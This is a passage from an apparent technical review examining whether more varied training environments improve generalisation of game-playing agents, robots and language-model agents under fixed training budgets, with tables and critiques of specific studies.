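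For agents, the equivalent is to train a separate agent on each environment, each with the full 7,680 samples, and test whether the agent trained on the mixture beats the best of them on unfamiliar environments. With 170 environments, this takes 170 extra runs. Part of the best agent's score will also be due to luck, so the researcher should retrain and retest it before comparing it with the agent trained on the mixture.

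A larger set may also have a better spread of difficulty, which matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. In a common method that Li and colleagues describe, the agent makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and the training program scores each attempt relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 16 about 85% of the time, compared with about 19% for an agent with a 10% chance.

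Suppose most of the environments in a set of 20 are too hard, while a set of 170 includes many of moderate difficulty. Both agents train on 7,680 samples, but the agent with 170 environments may learn from several times as many of them. A researcher can check for this by recording how often attempts at the same puzzle differ in reward, or prevent it by choosing both sets so that the untrained agent's success rates have a similar spread.

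### Measuring how different the environments are

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of environments, but it overstates diversity if some of them are near-copies. Many researchers therefore convert the text describing each environment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then choose environments whose embeddings are far apart.

Descriptions can make the same environment look like two, or make different environments look alike. The software in *AUTOENV* separates an environment's rules from its appearance, so it can present one set of rules as either a text adventure or a picture. The collection also includes eight environments with deliberately reversed meanings, where poison might restore health and water might reduce it. Such an environment could have nearly the same description as a normal survival game, even though an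 agent would need to behave in the opposite way.

Zhu and colleagues compare environments by the abilities an agent uses in them. They collected 40 attempts per environment, half from the model they planned to train and half from a stronger one. A third model split each attempt into steps such as "identifying the target position" and merged steps that meant the same thing. This gave 72 core abilities across 200 environments. Their selection program then adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

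$$\text{new abilities}-\text{similarity to those already chosen}-\text{conflict with those already chosen}.$$

Conflict here means that training on the two environments would push the network's weights in opposing directions.

The table gives scores on 30 held-out environments after training on sets chosen in different ways. Some of these environments require one answer and others require a series of moves.

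| How the researchers chose the training set | One answer: success rate | Series of moves: score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| At random, spread over existing categories | 17.9% | 7.1 |
| Different descriptions | 16.3% | 8.3 |
| Different program code | 18.6% | 9.9 |
| Different abilities, ignoring conflict | 18.5% | 6.8 |
| Different abilities, avoiding conflict | 21.0% | 12.2 |

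The full ability-based method did best, but this doesn't establish that abilities are the best measure of diversity. Without the check for conflict, it did no better than comparing program code, which needs no recorded attempts. Most of its advantage may therefore have come from avoiding conflict. Choosing by description didn't clearly improve on choosing at random. The differences are a few points each, so they could also depend on the particular sets.

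Zhang, Kong and colleagues proposed a distance that compares the records the same behaviour produces in two environments. It would handle both disguised copies and reversed meanings, but calculating it requires trying every way of acting from some chosen class, which is impractical for hundreds of environments. Li and colleagues consider the evaluation of diversity under-researched. Until researchers agree on a measure, a study should at least report the number of environments and one measure that doesn't depend on their wording.

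### Repeating a run and repeating the treatment

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the puzzles and in the agent's own attempts. A number called the random seed controls this. Running the same training with five seeds shows how much the result depends on this chance, but it tests only one set of environments, much like adding rats to a single cage tests only one cage.

To repeat the treatment, a researcher has to train on several different sets. Ecologists do the equivalent when they sow plots with different random groups of species, which *How to estimate complementarity and selection effects from an incomplete sample* calls "heterogeneous replication". Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 4 points between sets and 2 points between seeds. One set with ten seeds gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. Five sets with two seeds each also take ten runs, but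 reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points. Goddard and colleagues repeated their treatment this way, with new starting weights and newly drawn tasks, and got consistent results.

Drawing several independent sets of environments is difficult when the sets are large. Zhu and colleagues kept 30 of their 200 environments for testing, so only one training set of 170 was possible. Any two sets of 160 drawn from those 170 would share at least 150 environments. An experiment that uses nearly the whole pool can support conclusions only about that pool, and a researcher who wants several independent large sets needs a pool several times larger than each set.

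Zhu and colleagues also nested their sets in the experiment on the number of environments, so that each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Any difference between two agents therefore comes from the added environments or the change in practice, rather than from comparing unrelated collections. But a harmful environment stays in every later set, so the points on the curve are not independent evidence. A researcher could check them by adding the environments in several different orders.

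The same reasoning applies to the test. One hundred puzzles from each of 30 held-out environments make 3,000 puzzles, but with $r=0.1$ they provide only as much information as about 275 independent puzzles. For a claim about unfamiliar environments in general, adding test environments usually helps more than adding puzzles to each one.

### What a pretrained model has already practised

Starting both agents from identical weights, like choosing animals from the same litter, is of limited help if the weights come from **pretraining**, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and often images. Both agents have then already learned from varied data, and usually nobody outside the company that made the model knows what was in it.

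The starting scores in Zhu and colleagues' experiments show how unevenly earlier training can prepare a model for different environments. Before any training in these environments, their model solved 55.2% of the small sudokus when it received them as text, but only 11.0% of a rectangle-counting exercise. Its score on spiral_matrix fell from 76.2% to 18.8% when the puzzles came as pictures, with the same rules. An agent that trains only on spiral_matrix during the experiment has therefore clearly already learned a good deal that is relevant to other environments.

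A comparison between such agents measures what extra variety adds to already varied experience, as if every rat had grown up in the Berkeley group's outdoor pit before moving to the enriched or the bare cage. If pretraining amounted to 1,000 relevant environments, going from 20 to 170 would mean going from 1,020 to 1,170, and even a large benefit of variety might be hard to see. On the other hand, pretraining might make variety more useful, because a model that can already read the instructions can start learning from an unfamiliar environment at once. Starting the agents from the same weights doesn't show which of these happened.

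Repeating the experiment with different pretrained models helps in the same way that using many litters helped at Berkeley. Zhu and colleagues chose a set of environments using one model, then used the same set to train a larger model from the same family and another from a different family. For both, training on the chosen set gave better results than training on a random set. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's pretraining, but all three models were probably pretrained on much of the same internet text. Removing the influence of pretraining entirely requires starting from random weights, which is practical for agents that play simple games.

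## Fixed-budget experiments with game-playing agents and robots

In CoinRun, one such game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines the difficulty, the number and size of the sections, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are about four billion seeds. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on exactly 500 levels and test it on others it has never seen.

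### More levels, the same amount of practice

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels it had. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with newly generated training sets, so they repeated the treatment (the set of levels) as well as the training. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved afterward, for a three-layer network and a deeper one.

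| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: unseen levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

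With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all the training levels but only two-thirds of the unseen ones. With 4,000 levels, the gap between training and unseen levels shrank to about 2 points for the deeper network but was still 12 points for the three-layer one. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the agent as well as the game.

Because every agent took the same number of steps, extra practice can't explain the improvement. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million, nearly all of them once. In the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times. But the fixed budget doesn't separate variety from the amount of distinct data, because every new level is also a new sample. The extra levels may have taught the agent to handle a wider range of situations, or they may just have made memorising impossible.

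Preventing memorisation probably explains part of the gain. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels while occasionally replacing their chosen actions with random ones, so that they could not replay a memorised sequence of moves. These agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained on the same 500 levels without random actions.

### When training scores rise too

For the three-layer network in CoinRun, training scores fell as the number of training levels grew, as expected if larger sets are harder to memorise. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which agents collect coins scattered over a larger level, training scores fell and then rose. After each agent had trained for two billion steps, the average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. Scores on unseen levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. In a maze game,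 the share of training mazes that agents solved also rose, from 92% with 1,000 mazes to 99% with 16,000.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an "implicit curriculum". In a large set, an agent can learn a skill on easy levels and then use it on hard ones, whereas an agent with few levels can succeed by learning a separate solution for each. This is plausible, but the two billion steps were too few for agents to finish learning CoinRun-Platforms. With unlimited levels, the average training score levelled off at 20 only after about six billion steps. The extra levels may therefore have sped up learning without raising the score an agent could eventually reach on its training levels.

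Separate evidence suggests that the choice of practice levels matters. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes a method that replays levels according to how much the agent could still learn from them. Compared with choosing levels at random, it significantly narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels in 7 of 16 games. Fixing the number of training steps therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that larger sets of levels help because they have a better spread of difficulty.

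### New levels are not new games

Procgen is a collection of 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, with 200 million steps per agent. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough.

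In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order and restarted from the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training scores alone would not have shown this.

Procgen has 16 games, but each agent in the experiment on level counts practised and was tested on the same game, so the results amount to 16 repetitions of the CoinRun experiment. An unseen CoinRun level has the same controls, rules and goal as the training levels, just as the test patterns in the Hebb–Williams maze used the same box as the practice patterns. Zhang and colleagues argue that more practice of this kind mainly strengthens an agent within one set of rules, and that agents need to practise under changing rules to learn to adapt to new ones.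 The CoinRun and Procgen experiments can't test the second claim because each agent practised under only one set of rules.

Letting agents keep learning during the test doesn't change this. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then let them practise for two million steps on each of 20 unseen levels. Training on more levels helped both before and after practice, but the unseen levels were from the same game. Mandi and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, and it then learned an eleventh better than an arm starting from scratch. The eleventh task was new, but the pretrained arm had also had much more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

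*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of adding a game. It trains world models, networks that predict what a game will do next, on 100,000 frames of Atari play. The frames came either all from Amidar or half from Amidar and half from another game. When the other game was Assault, the networks could be made considerably larger before they began to overfit Amidar, even though they had seen half as much of it. Extra data can't explain this, because the total number of frames was the same. However, the experiment measures how well the networks predict a game they trained on, not how well they play a new one, and the benefit may depend on something particular to Assault.

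### XLand and AdA

XLand, DeepMind's three-dimensional simulated space, varies the rules as well as the layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained there on a huge range of generated worlds and multiplayer games. They rarely failed completely on tasks held out for testing. The agents trained in generations, each learning from the best agent of the previous one. Variety, total training and inherited skill increased together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

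A later DeepMind agent, AdA, was tested in a matched comparison. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), each task combines a world (a terrain with objects) and a game, which sets the goal and the rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, touching a black pyramid with a yellow ball might turn both into a cube. The rules can be hidden, so AdA gets several trials at each task and has to work out the rules from earlier trials through in-context learning.

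One group of agents drew its tasks from 200 million combinations of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the other from 25 billion combinations of 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The two groups had the same network size, memory length and method of selecting tasks, and both trained for 25 billion steps. Agents with the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, particularly on those they found hardest. The advantage was also greater for a network with 75 million parameters in its main part than for one with 23 million.

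This comparison separates the effect of variety from the effect of more distinct data better than CoinRun does. A trial lasts up to 300 steps and an episode has up to six trials. If episodes averaged 1,000 steps, each agent would play about 25 million of them. Even an agent with the smaller pool would rarely see the same combination twice, so repeated samples are unlikely to explain the result. The main difference would be how often the parts of those combinations recurred. If the agents drew tasks evenly, each world would appear about 6,000 times in the smaller pool and 500 times in the larger one.

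The comparison can't show whether the extra worlds or the extra games helped, because both increased at least tenfold. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that AdA would do better in a different kind of simulation. All the agents spent their first four billion frames learning to copy the same teacher, which had trained on the smaller pool, so even the agents with the larger pool began with habits from the smaller one. This probably reduced the difference between the two groups.

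Another AdA experiment kept the number of tasks roughly equal but varied how much they differed. Some agents trained in 4,000 differently shaped worlds, and others in one empty room with thousands of starting positions for the objects. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones, while in the varied worlds performance kept improving with network size up to at least 75 million parameters. This suggests counting starting positions as separate worlds greatly overstates variety. But the two groups had different teachers and took different tests, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the teachers' effect from the worlds'.

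Several newer fixed-budget comparisons use agents built on pretrained models, and their results disagree. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, reports a modest gain from spreading 3,000 recorded attempts over 80 environments instead of 10. Zhu and colleagues found that performance in unseen environments peaked and then fell as they added training environments, even when each new environment added 256 samples.

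### Robots that pour water in new kitchens

In robotics, "environment" usually means a place. A robot that pours water in an unfamiliar kitchen must handle new lighting, clutter and furniture, but the task and the robot's controls stay the same. The test is therefore more like a new CoinRun level than a new game, though real kitchens differ in ways nobody programmed.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the trained policies in more than 15,000 real-world robot trials. Their main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they visited 32 places, used different objects in each, and recorded just over 110 usable demonstrations per place. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of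 these place-and-object pairs, using different fractions of the demonstrations.

Testers ran the policies in eight new places, with two new sets of objects in each. They ran them in shuffled order without knowing which was which, much as the Berkeley technicians weighed brains under code numbers. They awarded up to three points for each step of a task, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

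Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law,

$$1-S=\beta P^{-\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the score and $P$ is the number of place-and-object pairs. Fitting this to their published scores gives $\beta\approx1.07$ and $\alpha\approx0.58$ for pouring, and $\beta\approx1.26$ and $\alpha\approx0.68$ for the mouse. Each doubling of the number of pairs therefore removes about a third of the remaining shortfall in pouring and nearly two-fifths with the mouse.

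Lin and colleagues use this law to predict that a score of 0.99 with the mouse would take 1,191 pairs. This extrapolates far beyond the six data points, the largest of which is at 32 pairs. The law also fails at the lower end, where it gives an impossible shortfall of more than 1 for a single pair.

The policies used to fit the power law were trained on all the demonstrations from each pair, so the total amount of data grew with the number of pairs. To check whether this explained the gains, Lin and colleagues also compared policies trained on roughly equal amounts of data. The table shows the pouring scores.

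| Total demonstrations (approximate) | 2 pairs | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 400 | | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 800 | | | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | | | | 0.76 | 0.92 |

With about 800 demonstrations, increasing the number of pairs from 8 to 32 raised the score from 0.63 to 0.84. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 800 in the same 8 pairs didn't raise it. Lin and colleagues conclude that diversity matters far more than the number of demonstrations, and recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations in each.

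The top row, with only 200 demonstrations, is an important exception. The robot did best with 8 pairs and worse with 32, where each pair supplied only about seven demonstrations. In the mouse task, the score also peaked early, at 0.82 with 16 pairs, and fell to 0.70 with 32. These dips could partly be noise, since scores for the same eight pairs varied by 0.06. But a dip in both tasks fits the idea that variety helps only when there is enough practice in each place.

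Policies in the same row also had roughly equal compute, because the researchers based training length on the total number of demonstrations. Extra data and training therefore can't explain the gains from left to right. The gains might still depend on which places the researchers chose, because the sets were nested and the experiment was not repeated with different selections.

The robot also relied on its vision network's earlier training on a large collection of images, without which 32 places would not have been enough. In one pouring experiment with 32 pairs and half the demonstrations, the policy scored 0.90 with the pretrained network and 0.03 when the network started from random weights.

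Experiments with other robot datasets also found that variety helps when the amount of data is about the same. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them in support of its own highly varied collection of videos of people at work. The first used DROID, a dataset recorded in 564 scenes, and found that a subset with fewer scenes but the same amount of data gave worse results in unfamiliar conditions. In the second, with the robot RT-1, removing a quarter of the tasks but only 3% of the data hurt generalisation as much as removing 49% of the data. The RT-1 experiment comes closer to testing the effect of different kinds of problem, but the removed tasks may have been especially relevant to the evaluation.

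### From 3 homes to 104

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety in training locations on a two-armed, wheeled robot that tidies homes. They trained versions of it on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version trained for 40,000 steps on the same number of unique samples, so the versions with fewer locations did not repeat their data more often. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, this design controls for the amount of distinct data.

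The robots then worked in mock homes that were not in the training data. They had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, pick up laundry and make a bed. They earned points for each part of a task. For example, placing four dishes in the sink was worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink. Average performance generally improved with the number of training locations.

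Black and colleagues also trained a version on data from the test homes. The robot trained on 104 locations did about as well, even though it had never seen those homes. This suggests that direct experience of the homes would have improved its performance little.

In a separate test, a person named one of five objects on a kitchen counter, and the robot had to pick it out. Training in more locations improved performance with both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, but faster with the familiar kinds. Black and colleagues point out that every new home adds new household items, so the benefit may come from the objects as much as from the rooms. A larger set of homes is also more likely to include one that resembles a test home.

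Before training on recordings from the wheeled robot, every version had trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in many different homes. The improvement from 3 locations to 104 therefore came on top of already varied experience. When Black and colleagues left out the earlier training on other robots' data, even the version with all 104 locations did significantly worse. Leaving it out reduced both the amount and the variety of the data, so the drop can't be credited to variety alone.

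### Variety that did not help

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared kinds of variety directly. They made three training sets from over a million recordings of one type of robot, each set a tenth the size of the original. The first set covered only a tenth of the scenes. The second covered the tenth of the tasks that best matched the test, such as those involving pouring or folding. The third had a random tenth of the recordings from every task. All the robots then received the same further training on four test tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

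| Earlier training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Few scenes | 0.33 |
| Few tasks, chosen for relevance | 0.36 |
| Full variety | 0.46 |

The result is stronger because only 59% of the varied set's recordings involved the skills the robot would need, compared with 71% of the set chosen for relevance. Neither extra data nor a greater share of relevant practice can explain why the varied set did better. However, the researchers trained on only one set of each kind, so the few-scenes score may depend on which scenes they drew.

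Variety in scenes mattered more than variety in tasks when the test conditions changed. With distracting objects in view, the full-variety set beat the few-scenes set by 0.13 and the few-tasks set by 0.09. When objects and surroundings were new, the advantages were 0.13 and 0.08.

A variety of robot bodies, by contrast, was not essential. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of data from 22 kinds of robot, with one pretrained on data from a single kind. They then trained both to control a simulated arm that appeared only in the 22-robot data. With 125 demonstrations per task, the 22-robot model did slightly better. With 250 the two were equal, and with more the single-robot model did better. The single-robot model also scored higher on a real two-armed robot, 0.43 against 0.38.

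The two collections differed in size, quality and tasks as well as in the number of robots, so this was not a fixed-budget comparison. Shi and colleagues say they are not claiming that training on one robot is generally better. The result shows that a model can learn to control a new body without training on many bodies, but not whether adding more bodies to an otherwise identical collection would help.

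Differences between the people who demonstrate a task can make learning harder. These robots learn to predict a short sequence of movements from what they see. If one person moves a slice of bread quickly and another moves it along the same path slowly, the robot sees nearly the same picture but has to predict two different sequences. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the usual speed for each situation, then adjusted the recordings to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53 without new recordings, about the gain they would expect from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. They kept differences in the path, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, because those can be useful alternatives.

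Amirian and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six people performed worse than one trained on 200 from a single experienced person. Some of the six were less skilled, so the worse performance could be due to having several teachers, having less skilled ones, or both.

A 2026 experiment by Long and colleagues goes against the general pattern. They trained robots partly on videos of people's daily activities, keeping the number of clips at 200,000. Increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone gave no consistent improvement, but choosing clips with a steady camera and visible hands helped. Compared with using no human video, the filtered clips improved the robots' performance and the unfiltered clips worsened it, although the differences were only about one or two percentage points.

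## Language-model agents trained on more environments with the same number of samples

Language models make it easy to vary an environment's rules as well as its contents, because a program can present a sorting exercise, a Sudoku or a poker game to the same model. Three experiments have used this to change the number of environments without changing the number of training samples, and their results conflict. Zeng and colleagues found that agents trained in more environments always did better in unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues found that extra environments stopped helping and could make an agent worse. In a study of coding, training in four environments was better than training in one for mathematics, but not on every measure of programming.

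### From 1 to 256 text environments

Zeng and colleagues built four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest has only one environment, multiplication. The set of 4 adds division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 adds problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. The largest has 256 environments. They trained four models on each set. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and the other three were smaller models that had already learned to reason step by step. All four models did better on the 2,500 held-out problems with each larger training set.

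Extra distinct data can't explain this, as it might in CoinRun, because the multiplication agent also had a steady supply of new problems.

Zeng and colleagues used **adaptive difficulty** to make the experiment fair to the multiplication agent, which might otherwise have soon mastered its problems and had nothing left to learn. Every environment starts at its easiest level. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the hardest level available, the training program checks whether it got 90% of them right. If so, the program adds a harder level, which for multiplication means longer numbers. The program draws problems from at most the four hardest levels available, so the easiest ones eventually drop out.

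The levels rise separately in each environment. After 400 updates on the set of 256 environments, some had reached level 12 and others were still at level 0. Giving all 256 a fixed range from level 0 to level 20 produced worse agents than the adaptive version, even though that range included every level the adaptive version had reached.

### Equal updates, unequal generation

Each update to the model uses 128 problems with 16 attempts at each. The program discards any problem on which all 16 attempts earn the same reward, and tries others until it has kept 128. Every agent therefore trains on the same number of problems per update, but some may have to generate many more attempts to find them. An update takes about 160 problems and 2,560 attempts if 80% of problems are kept, but 320 problems and 5,120 attempts if only 40% are.

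Attempts also differ in length, and the smaller models could write up to 24,576 tokens in each. Zeng and colleagues report that their runs took roughly 350 to 1,500 hours of processor time, but don't give a figure for each set. Their "identical" training setups therefore probably did not use equal compute. The difference matters to a developer who pays for generation, but it is a weak explanation for the better scores, because discarded attempts don't change the model.

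The choice of environments is a bigger concern. Zeng and colleagues drew one set of each size and report no repeat runs. Their single-environment set contains only multiplication, which may be unusually poor preparation for puzzles about graphs and strings. An agent trained only on finding paths through networks, for example, might have done much better.

The set of 256 environments also contains close relatives of some test environments. The test includes SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and DoubleStackSorting, while the set of 256 includes SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and SingleStackSorting, none of which is in the set of 16. Some of the gain from 16 to 256 may therefore come from practice on near-copies. Separately scoring the test environments that have no close relative in the training set would show how much.

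Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic, which are less similar to the training problems. The model had already stopped improving on its original training set of about 136,000 problems. Training in the environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 processor-hours, while more training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 processor-hours.

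In another comparison, training on the 400 environments led to scores about 2 points higher than training on a set of 103,000 mathematics problems, after the same number of updates. These results show that training on the collection helps agents with tasks well beyond its own puzzles, but not that the number of environments is the reason, because no agent in these comparisons trained on a smaller part of the collection.

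### From 20 to 170 environments with pictures

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the agents had to work from pictures. They trained on 7,680 samples in total regardless of the number of environments, and their performance rose and fell irregularly as that number increased. The table gives scores on the 30 held-out environments for two model sizes. Twenty of the environments ask for a single answer, and the other ten require a series of moves.

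| Training set | 4-billion model: one answer | 4-billion model: series of moves | 8-billion model: one answer | 8-billion model: series of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 9.5 | 16.3% | 11.2 |
| 30 random environments | 17.9% | 7.1 | 20.8% | 9.5 |
| All 170 environments | 17.6% | 8.3 | 19.6% | 12.5 |
| 30 environments chosen for their abilities | 21.0% | 12.2 | 23.2% | 17.0 |

Agents trained on all 170 environments did about as well as agents trained on 30 random ones. They were slightly worse at tasks that needed a single answer and slightly better at tasks that needed a series of moves. Adding 140 environments made little difference when it cut the number of samples per environment from 256 to about 45, so these scores don't show that variety hurts.

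Zhu and colleagues then gave every environment 256 samples. The smaller model's scores when trained on all 170 environments rose to 20.5% and 9.8, so the fixed total had given it too few samples per environment. It now beat the agent trained on 30 random environments on both measures, though with 5.7 times as much data, but still did no better than the agent trained on the 30 chosen environments.

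The results for intermediate numbers of environments are less favorable to variety. With 256 samples per environment, success in the held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. The researchers also tracked 20 environments that were in every training set. Success on new puzzles from these peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160, although every run included the same amount of practice on each of the 20. This is the experiment's best evidence that adding environments can hurt performance.

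However, Zhu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a bad run could have produced part of the drop. The figures also fit poorly with the table. If both used the same scoring, training on 60 unselected environments gave 36.4%, far above the 21.0% for single answers after training on the 30 chosen ones, with only twice the data. The researchers don't explain this difference, and until someone does, the trend in the curve is more informative than the scores themselves.

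### What mixing six environments cost

Zhu and colleagues made text and picture versions of six environments to test whether pictures make it harder to train one agent on several environments. For each version, they trained a separate agent on each environment and one agent on all six. The table compares each single-environment agent with the agent trained on all six.

| Environment | Text: alone | Text: mixed | Pictures: alone | Pictures: mixed |
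|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition tables | 37.5% | 36.1% | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| Small sudoku | 82.1% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 59.1% |
| Counting rectangles | 61.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 51.5% |
| Rotating a grid | 92.0% | 93.3% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Reading a grid in a spiral | 93.7% | 94.9% | 43.5% | 40.8% |
| Noughts-and-crosses questions | 55.8% | 52.6% | 45.1% | 39.3% |
| Average | 70.4% | 69.5% | 48.4% | 43.2% |

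Mixing reduced the average by 1.3% in text and 10.7% with pictures, relative to the specialists' scores. Sudoku accounts for nearly half the loss with pictures. With only six environments, replacing one could change the average considerably.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to negative transfer, in which training on one environment worsens performance on another. But all their fixed-budget runs used 7,680 samples, which would leave the mixed agent with about 1,280 per environment, a sixth of what each specialist received. Less practice in each environment could explain the loss without negative transfer. Perhaps a sixth of the practice is enough to learn sudoku from text but not from pictures. Training a mixed agent on 46,080 samples would settle this, since it would get as much practice in each environment as the specialists.

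The specialists' scores outside their own environments measure interference more directly, because they are compared with the untrained model's scores. By this measure, interference was not clearly worse with pictures than with text. In text, training only on rectangle counting reduced success at noughts-and-crosses questions from 47.6% to 42.1%. The largest such loss with pictures was from 25.0% to 22.1%, for rotating a grid after training on noughts-and-crosses. Losses were more common with pictures, affecting 9 of the 30 pairs of training and test environments compared with 6 in text, but most were too small to mean much. Most pairs showed a gain in both versions.

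### When gradients conflict

Zhu and colleagues also looked for interference inside the network. A **gradient** lists how much to change each of the network's weights to increase reward fastest. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients for two environments. A small training step of size $\epsilon$ along $g_i$ changes the expected reward $J_j$ in the second environment by approximately

$$\Delta J_j\approx\epsilon\,(g_i\cdot g_j).$$

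If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, practice in the first environment makes the agent worse in the second. Dividing the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In a network with two weights, the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) have a cosine similarity of about −0.71. Both would increase the second weight but move the first in opposite directions.

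The cosines between environments were more extreme with pictures than with text, and several were strongly negative. This may be because every environment depends on the same parts of the network to read its pictures. Training on sudoku might adjust those parts to recognise digits in a way that makes lines or colours harder to distinguish.

Two other papers disagree about how common these conflicts are. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports frequent conflicts when models practise several domains together through reinforcement learning, with large differences between parts of the network. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that gradients from different tasks in reinforcement learning are nearly at right angles, which would mean little interference. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning updates depend on how attempts at the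 same problem differ, so whatever the attempts share largely cancels out. This does not happen in imitation learning.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) supports part of this with a different test, merging models trained separately on mathematics, programming and following instructions. Models trained by reinforcement learning lost less performance when merged if their training used failed attempts as well as successful ones.

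Training can still do harm when gradients are at right angles. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Some abilities got much worse even though the gradients for the whole network were nearly at right angles. The changes were concentrated in a small share of the weights, where an average over the whole network could hide them, so Zhu and colleagues could have missed some conflicts by comparing only overall gradients. A short return to mathematics at the end of training raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04.

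### How the chosen 30 environments did better

The selection program rewards new abilities and penalises similarity and conflict. For conflict, it counts only the worst case between a candidate and any environment already in the set, and it ignores positive cosines. It stops once the set covers all 72 core abilities, which took 30 environments. Without the similarity penalty, it took 41, and an agent trained on them scored 18.6% and 11.0 in the held-out environments, compared with 21.0% and 12.2 for the full method.

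The full method may have succeeded partly because it used information about the test. Zhu and colleagues compiled the 72 abilities from all 200 environments, including the 30 held-out ones. No agent trained on the held-out environments, but the program kept adding training environments until they covered every core ability that the test required. The random set was chosen without this information. Compiling the list of abilities from only the other 170 environments would make the comparison fairer.

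Practising the right abilities may also matter less than perceiving the puzzle correctly. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained 4-billion-parameter model a text description of each picture, its success on single answers in the held-out environments rose from 13.8% to 30.6%, a larger gain than any training set in the table produced. They also inspected 200 failures and found that the model often misread the picture or misunderstood how its actions would change the situation. Training on a wider range of rules probably does little to help an agent that can't tell where the pieces are.

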